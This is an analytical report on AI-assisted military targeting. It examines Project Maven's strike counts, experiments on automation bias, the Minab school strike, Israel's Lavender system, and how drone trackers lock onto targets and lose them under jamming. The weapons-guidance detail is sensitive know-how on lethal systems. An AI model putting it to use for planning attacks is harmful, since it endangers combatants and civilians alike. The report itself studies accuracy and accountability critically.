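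A teaching slide by Van Hoofstat (2018) shows how this extra time can reduce expected casualties. The slide uses a five-level scale for collateral damage similar to the one in US doctrine, though it is not US doctrine itself. Its sample entry is a headquarters in Tripoli, to be attacked with a Mk-82 bomb, with an estimate of "D:250, N:12". This apparently means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night for the same building and bomb, since the entry is also marked "Night time attack only".

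CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks software could shorten the three-day planning cycle for air sorties. The main obstacle it found is that individual units keep much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets that a central system cannot read.

For targets found during an operation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of care but accept that staff may know less about the target when they attack. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains the detailed procedures, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders cannot check how much less is acceptable.

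A target can also be officially "time-sensitive", but only the commander of the whole joint force can put it in this category, after accepting the higher risk of acting quickly. The manual's examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards American forces and a wanted enemy leader whose location has just become known. An ordinary truck would not normally qualify, even if it might soon move. Much of the speed in attacking a time-sensitive target comes from earlier decisions, since the manual tells staff to settle priorities, rehearse procedures and delegate authority in advance.

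Maven has functions for both kinds of targeting, but the danger differs. With the truck, the evidence may be thin. With a planned target, it may be thorough but old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want staff to confirm, before carrying out a planned strike, that the target still matters and that its location is accurate. (A later section examines the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in a building that had reportedly once been part of a military complex.)

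### Twenty people and a cell of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Pentagon says the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practise the whole sequence, from finding possible targets to filtering out unlawful ones and assigning the rest to firing units. They begin with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

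Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise in June 2023. They report that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

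This suggests a very large saving in labour, but the comparison is loose. The study doesn't define "performance", say how many targets each cell handled or give an error rate for either. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, with an enemy trying to hide and civilians moving about, while the soldiers at Scarlet Dragon were attacking practice targets. The armed forces also had twenty years in between to improve their other equipment. The count of 20 apparently leaves out the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers, the developers who revised the software every 90 days and the people who labelled its training images.

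Others have since repeated the comparison without a new test. CSET restated it in 2026. In an interview quoted by Sandboxx, Chad Wahlquist of Palantir gave a version in which 2,000 intelligence officers had become 20, "doing it in rapid succession as well".

Probasco recounts that soldiers in the exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. These users evidently did not accept everything on the screen, though they had developers close at hand and had been told to look for faults.

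Army leaders' next goal was 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 split these equally, with one person per decision, each decision would get 72 seconds. That could be ample time to reject a "tank" in a lake, but very little to work out who is inside a farmhouse. Sandboxx later wrote that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, but it cites no test, and a software nomination is different from a person's considered decision.

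General John Cogbill of Central Command told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute. This seems to be the time it takes to hand a target from one part of the force to another. It does not include the time someone spent deciding that the object was a target.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The highest strike counts come from the 2026 war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. After three weeks the pace was between 300 and 500 targets a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

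The first day is probably a poor guide to how fast a headquarters can deal with something it has just found. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell regional commands to keep databases of targets that match their war plans, and an attacker who chooses when to begin can have the first day's list ready. Many of those 1,000 targets were probably on file before the war. Maven may have helped staff build the list, check it and assign weapons, which would be a gain. But the total doesn't show how long staff spent on each target or when they first identified it.

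GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's estimate that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Hvylya gives the starting point as 100. An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Since 100 × 10 × 5 is 5,000, these figures look like versions of one estimate rather than independent measurements.

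"Processed" is also a vague word. Kraus reports that on its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 "points of interest" to Ukraine. These often gave an object's elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location, and Ukraine then had to decide what to do with them. The average of 340 strikes a day in Iran is far below 5,000, so processing capacity probably did not limit the campaign. The supply of aircraft and munitions, the number of worthwhile targets or the commanders' caution may have mattered more.

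None of these numbers measures accuracy, because strikes on the right and wrong buildings both add to the total. If staff had misidentified 1% of the 13,000 targets, there would have been 130 mistaken strikes, or 1,300 at 10%, and Stanley could still have announced the same total. A good decision can even lower the total, as when an analyst notices that a "military" truck is delivering vegetables and prevents a strike.

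To measure accuracy, someone would have to establish what was at each location, whether it was a lawful target when the weapon arrived, and whom the strike hurt. It would also help to know how many of the software's proposals people rejected, and why. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed in the war. CSET quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but the statement doesn't show how often those decisions are right.

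### What happens to the time saved

Maven's supporters say it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, its founding director, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time "just to get the damn data together" and 3% analysing it. Stanley says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a looser count of "six, eight, ten". Copying coordinates from one screen to another is tedious, and Probasco considers the manual process full of openings for mistakes.

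Not every delay was a safeguard. Sandboxx reports that Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, described aircraft in past wars circling for hours as they waited for permission to release a weapon. Some of that time went to studying the target, but much of it went to finding a suitable aircraft, arranging fuel and waiting for someone to pass on a message. A shorter wait also leaves less time for the truck to drive off or a family to arrive.

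Critics reply that the old pauses gave people chances to check a target, even if nobody had designed them for that purpose. An officer who retyped the truck's coordinates had to look at them again. A colleague who received the printout might ask why there was a tractor beside the truck. When one person can go from a detection to a strike order on a single screen, those chances disappear unless someone puts them back. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is now so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding". One officer described to her how he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* asked her what happens when the friction around lethal force is gone.

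Cukor's percentages allow a rough test of the two arguments. If the cell of 2,000 in 2003 had spent 3% of its time on analysis, that would equal 60 people analysing full time. A cell of 20 that did nothing but analyse would have a third as much time for the same number of targets. Cukor was speaking loosely, and about analysts in general, so the exact ratio means little. But the comparison shows that removing clerical work does not guarantee more judgement per target if an army also removes most of the people.

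The outcome depends on how commanders use the time saved. They could keep the number of targets steady and have each one examined for longer, perhaps by a second analyst. But the goals that officers and officials have announced are to make more decisions an hour and process more targets a day. Hvylya quotes General Cogbill as saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good". He is surely right about a missile launcher that is about to fire, but when the target is a building that has stood for ten years, spending another hour on the file does little harm and may be enough for someone to notice that the people using the building have changed.

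The software's records could also help to settle the argument. Because so much of the work now passes through one system, they could show how long an analyst had the evidence open before accepting a detection, and what share of detections analysts rejected. In their public remarks on Iran, Stanley and Cooper gave the number of targets and the speed of the process, but not the time analysts had the evidence open or the share of detections they rejected.

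## How carefully people check what the software proposes

Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he did not say how many of the software's mistakes those humans catch. An officer who accepts every detection catches no mistakes, even though a person has approved every target.

The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, such as a "military truck" label on a vegetable van. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from software.

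### What a review is worth

In the earlier example of a town with some military traffic, the software correctly flagged 70 military vehicles and wrongly flagged 198 civilian ones, for a precision of 26%. If an analyst checks every flag, keeps 95% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 67 military and 20 civilian vehicles get through, and precision rises to 77%. A hastier analyst who keeps the same share of true flags but rejects only half of the false ones lets 99 civilian vehicles through, and precision rises only to 40%.

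The table applies the same two analysts to all four places in that example.

| Where the drone is flying | Precision with no review | Analyst rejects half of false flags | Analyst rejects 90% of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town far from the fighting | 3% | 6% | 25% |
| A town with some military traffic | 26% | 40% | 77% |
| A supply route | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| A front that civilians have mostly left | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

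In the quiet town, three out of four vehicles that the careful analyst approves are still civilian. At the front, the same analyst rejects 18 civilian vehicles but also 315 military ones. A commander there may well think the review does more harm than good, unless one of the 18 is an ambulance. In all of these places, the analyst cannot recover vehicles that the software never flagged.

A second, equally careful analyst would cut the 20 civilian vehicles that got through in the second town to two if the two analysts' mistakes were unrelated. But those 20 probably look the most like army trucks. If the second analyst sees the same blurred frame, along with a colleague's approval, all 20 could get through again. Catching them takes different information, such as a view from another angle or a report on who owns each vehicle.

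### Eighty-six seconds per target

Such information takes time to find. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If ten reviewers had shared the work around the clock, each target could have had about 14 minutes of one reviewer's time.

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent, since staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Over 48 hours, the same ten reviewers would have had 29 minutes per target. Several people may also have examined one target for different reasons, while another target got only a glance.

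The arithmetic is more useful for estimating how many people a proper check would need. Suppose it takes an hour to compare a building's latest satellite image with older ones and look it up on a public map. Ten people on duty at all hours could check 1,000 targets in a little over four days. At the campaign's later average of about 340 strikes a day, the same check would occupy about 14 people at any one time, or a few dozen staff working in shifts. That seems a modest number for a system with more than 100,000 users.

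### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Time alone does not make people use a machine's advice well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In the ten rounds that followed five practice rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

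In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether this teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The pattern fits that explanation, but very few people were at the expert end. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

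Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right, so the figures measure reliance on the adviser rather than automation bias. People relied on it more when they were unsure. They switched on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. An analyst looking at a truck twelve pixels wide is unsure in much the same way.

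In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
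|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, estimated for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most informative because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. It also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and trust in it. On this measure, wrong advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve and the young civilians almost one time in five.

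Training may explain part of the difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

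The last row probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Only about half of the advice was right, so if every case in the row (44% of all rounds) were a rejection, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The study still calls these cases algorithm aversion and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

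Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in training (4.6%), while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, but both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong in the experiment, so trusting the tested one more brought no benefit. An analyst who hears only that a detector has passed its tests is in a similar position. It would be more useful to know how often the detector has recently been wrong on similar ground and in similar weather.

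Neither study can show how often a real targeting cell approves a false detection. Participants' mistakes killed nobody, and participants could not ask for another picture or consult a colleague. The AI was also wrong half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the first table's example at the front, only one flag in 316 is false, so a reviewer could work for hours without seeing a false one. The experiments may therefore understate how readily people approve false detections where the software is most accurate.

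The questionnaire given to the cadets is even weaker evidence. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned the other way. But people who answer a survey cautiously may not check carefully when they are tired and on duty. The experiments also tested only errors of commission. Participants always saw some advice before they could revise an answer, so the researchers could not measure what people do when a system fails to give a warning it should have given.

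### The school in Minab

Omission may have mattered more in the deadliest known targeting error of the Iran war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from anonymous officials. By 11 March, investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

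The error arose because the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, before it became a school. New walls and a separate entrance were visible in satellite images. A Bloomberg investigation published on 19 September, as summarised by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, found that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The school also had its own website, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

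*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer, states that intelligence officers are expected to verify old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with newer imagery or data. Semafor reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison. A reviewer who saw only the old file had little reason to doubt it, even after reading it for a long time.

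The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, officials could have checked the intelligence again but chose not to.

AI's role is still disputed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and that the language model Claude "does not directly create targets". According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. No public account shows that a vision model misclassified the school as a barracks.

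Bloomberg's September findings suggest a different kind of failure. Officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the file was sound. This is compatible with Semafor's account, since people created the bad record and people failed to check it. It is harder to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated warnings, unless those came from a different program or reached different staff.

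*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists several causes, including old imagery and staff cuts, although its headline names only AI. It also mentions a "gutted" civilian-protection office, and cuts of that kind remove people whose job is to object. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (OPB, 2026) reports that Congress had created a special Pentagon office to prevent such accidents.

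The inquiry has moved slowly. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. That review seems the most likely way to establish who, if anyone, saw the 2019 note.

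Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The one-hour check described above supports that view, because looking at a recent image was feasible. Answering the lawyers' questions about intent and individual responsibility requires evidence that the Pentagon has not released.

### Lavender and the scoring of people

Lavender, an Israeli military system that often comes up in the same debate, was not mainly a vision system. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using data such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. According to the report, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

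A score of this kind is harder to check than a box around a truck, because there is no single picture to compare it with. In Airwars' invented strike, software gives a man called Christo a seven out of ten for probable membership of the opposing army, and seven is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to go through Christo's translated social media posts, contacts and movements, but runs out of time, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. To test the score properly, the analyst would have to investigate Christo from the beginning.

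Intelligence officers told +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They said this continued even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. Checking the target's sex could reveal an error only when the person marked was a woman.

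The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and that it assesses every strike to limit civilian harm.

Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, responsibility would shift from hurried analysts to the officers who set the cut-off. People wrongly placed above the cut-off would be in just as much danger, and an analyst working under such rules might have little freedom to refuse. Outsiders have no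 records that would settle which account is more accurate.

### Software as a check on people

People also misidentify targets without AI. The analysts who outperformed Maven in the US tests scored only 84%. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The reverse happened in 2003, when failures in Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say that an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings made those accidents more likely.

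Software could have helped in Minab too. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A program could run that comparison on 1,000 targets without the fatigue that human checkers face, and it would not have to judge who is a combatant. The comparison would help only where the public map is correct.

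The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way makes sense if an alert sends someone back to the imagery, but it could repeat the problem if staff come to assume that a target without an alert has passed every check.

There is little evidence so far for the broader claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The headline makes the stronger claim that civilian harm increased. An increase after the software arrived doesn't prove that the software caused it, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

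The Pentagon's case rests more on how much the system is used. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) said Maven's developers had built tools that "amplify human judgment", and cited a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. Neither figure measures how well those users judge.

In March, House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, Common Dreams reported. On 16 September, five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university testified in Washington at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans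 can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to issue or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) wants allied governments to go further and agree now on which judgements must stay human. Summers cites British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A second adviser who considers a different question is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake than a second analyst looking at the same box.

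A headquarters could measure how well its reviewers check the software's proposals. Airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. In an exercise, an army could add old cases with known answers to the queue, including a barracks that has become a school, and count how many the reviewers stop.

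## Drones that follow a target the operator has chosen

Suppose a commander sends a small attack drone after the canvas-topped truck. It will probably be a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video from its camera. If the radio link fails on the final approach, the pilot can no longer see the truck or steer the drone. Makers on both sides have therefore turned to terminal guidance, now the most common use of computer vision aboard strike drones. The pilot marks the truck while the picture is still good. After this moment, called the target lock, software aboard the drone steers it the rest of the way, and the attack can go ahead without further human input.

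### Why the radio link fails near the target

Jammers drown out a drone's signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones cover much wider areas. According to a 2024 Reuters report in Kyiv Post, a drone that loses its link either drops to the ground or carries straight on. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles by the autumn of 2024. David Hambling of Forbes, whose report Euromaidan Press summarised, estimated that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target.

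Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Ukrainian pilots lose drones to their own side's jammers as well.

Small multicopters fly at up to about 110 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone crosses 250 metres of jamming in about eight seconds. If the pilot locks on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, the software only has to keep the drone pointed at the target for that long. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He says that without the extra guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

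A lock is less useful against jammers placed along the front line, because the pilot has to fly the drone past them before there is a target to mark. Partly for that reason, both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can also see the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact.

### From the search to the lock

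The pilot first flies to the area and searches it through the camera. On some drones, software helps by drawing boxes around possible targets. The German newspaper Bild analysed strike videos that Ukraine's Azov corps had filmed near Dobropillia, in the east of the country. According to OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, the videos show green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around objects the system has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red.

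The footage is good evidence that a person confirmed those targets, but weaker evidence of how carefully operators check. Units choose which videos to publish, and they are unlikely to publish one in which the operator rejected several boxes in a row. Sergey Sumlenny, a Berlin analyst, told Bild that the strikes were not fully automatic because the front was too chaotic and drones might hit Ukrainian equipment.

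Cheaper systems don't draw boxes around objects in the picture, so the pilot has to find the target unaided. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, estimated in 2024 that a simple module of this kind, able to lock onto a shape in the picture, would add about $150 to the price of a drone.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of the target lock on Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a square cursor over a black SUV and selected "pixel lock". He took his hands off the controller, and the drone went into a slow dive towards the car. For half an hour, the driver could not escape the drone.

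A tracker of this kind typically stores the appearance of the marked patch of the image. In each new frame, it searches near where the patch should be and takes the best match as the object's new position. If that position is to the left of the drone's course, the flight software turns left. The loop repeats many times a second until impact. As the drone approaches a truck, the truck grows in the picture and shows different sides, so the tracker also has to keep updating the stored appearance. This updating lets it follow the truck around a bend, but if a branch of a hedge covers half the truck for a moment, part of the branch may enter the stored appearance, and the tracker may then follow the hedge.

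The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that one of its algorithms follows the target while a second flies the drone, and that a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

A basic tracker can follow an object without classifying it, so it cannot correct a pilot who misidentifies a target. During the NORDA test, the pilot turned the drone around, and the screen showed an option to lock onto the van he was sitting in.

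The New York Times reports a 2025 combat strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had seen signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there. Jamming had defeated two attacks by ordinary drones. For the third, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed it was the right building. Lipa locked onto it and flipped a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall.

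The warehouse was an easy target for a tracker because it was large and did not move. The two men identified the building and believed, from the earlier surveillance, that soldiers were inside. Nobody could establish afterwards whether the explosion had hurt anyone. Lipa counted the strike as a success because the Russians would now have to move.

### Matching the ground to a map

Drones also use cameras to work out where they are when jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Software compares the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images or a terrain model and calculates the drone's position from the match. The New York Times article describes a one-pound box from the American company Vermeer that does this with two cameras. The box neither sends nor receives signals, so it can't be jammed. The US Air Force has hired Vermeer to develop a version that navigates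 by the sky, for flights above cloud or over water, where few landmarks are visible.

With this kind of navigation, people choose the coordinates before launch, and the software guides the drone there regardless of what is at that location. When the software fails, it typically puts the drone in the wrong place, rather than following the wrong object as a tracker might. Even if the navigation worked perfectly, a planner working from an old file, as in Minab, could send the drone to the wrong building.

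The two functions often work in sequence. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the defence ministry's description of "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator controls the drone at first. Once it reaches a set area, onboard software finds its position by matching the ground, recognises military equipment and places a tracking marker on it. Despite the ministry's general assurance that an operator makes the final decision, this description does not mention anyone approving the marker. (The next section covers drones that choose the target themselves.)

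### What can change after the lock

After the operator locks the drone onto a target, no further human decision is required, but the lock may come well before impact. NORDA's early modules could fly the last 400 metres alone, and by the summer of 2025 the company had raised this to 2,000 metres. At 110 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the time between lock and impact from 13 seconds to just over a minute. In that time, someone walking at a normal pace covers about 90 metres, and a car in town traffic can cover nearly a kilometre.

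The pilot also has less information at long range, where the truck may be only a few pixels wide. NORDA's screen enlarges the object, but this adds no detail. Without a longer lens, a pilot who locks on at maximum range has much poorer evidence for choosing a target than one who waits until the drone is closer.

If the truck drives under some trees, the tracker has nothing to compare, and it may lose the truck or start following whatever looks most like it. The drone in the NORDA test had a clear view throughout, so the test did not show how Underdog performs when the target is hidden.

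Trackers can also switch to another object in plain view. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Russia probably lost only a drone through that error, but a parked civilian car could have been where the debris was. "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Forbes that a system his unit tried could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background. He said locking on was especially difficult in summer.

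An attack can also become unlawful while the lock works perfectly. If a woman walks up to the truck to speak to the driver, the tracker still finds the truck in every frame, but it only compares patches of the image and doesn't alert the pilot to her. Her arrival raises the expected harm to civilians, so any earlier judgment the pilot made about that harm is out of date.

Michael thought the feature could be useful against small groups of infantry on roads. But a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, and so is no longer a lawful target, will still look enough like the stored image for the drone to keep following him.

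A pilot with a working link can often still intervene. In the NORDA test, the pilot twice took back control just before the drone reached the windscreen. But for VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, CSIS describes only small corrections to the drone's path after lock-on, which pilots use to steer towards thinner armour. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A fast drone travels 60 to 90 metres in that time, so a pilot who first sees the woman when the drone appears to be 50 metres away is too late to intervene.

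Without a link, nobody can call off the attack. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, acknowledged this to The New York Times when discussing his own drones: pilots can abort, but may be unable to when communications fail. Pilots use the lock mainly because they expect jamming, so they are most likely to lose the power to abort in exactly the attacks for which they need the lock. A second drone overhead, like the one that filmed the explosion at Borysivka, lets the crew watch but not intervene. (A later section considers whether this makes such drones autonomous weapons.)

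### Where the 80% hit rate comes from

The most repeated claim about these drones is that AI raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 30–50% to about 80%. Both figures come from Makarchuk's July 2024 interview with Reuters. He said 30–50% was the rate for most FPV units at the time, with new pilots as low as 10%, and predicted about 80% for drones with AI.

That autumn, Reuters still called it a prediction. So did *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024), which said Makarchuk had "projected" it. But in an article for the US Army War College the following October, Kirichenko (2025) gave the same figures and reported the rise to around 80% as already achieved.

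CSIS reports a different increase in hit rate, from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeeded only 10% to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reached 30% to 50%. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the pilot's skill. A 75% success rate is five times that of a pilot who succeeds 15% of the time, but only one and a half times that of one who succeeds 50% of the time. CSIS adds that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates and is not separate evidence, since at a 12% hit rate a hit takes about eight attempts on average.

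A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertises a third figure, an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance". That wording suggests that the makers counted only drones that had reached the final approach, which could make the rate much higher than if they had counted every drone launched.

| Out of 100 drones launched | Pilot steers to the end | Software steers after lock |
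|---|---|---|
| Lost before the pilot finds a target | 40 | 40 |
| Begin a final approach | 60 | 60 |
| Hit | 24 | 48 |
| Hits as a share of launches | 24% | 48% |
| Hits as a share of final approaches | 40% | 80% |

In this example, the lock doubles the number of hits in each row. But someone who compares the 24% from a unit's launch records with the 80% from a manufacturer's pamphlet will conclude that the lock more than triples them. None of the published claims is clear enough about what was counted to rule out this mistake.

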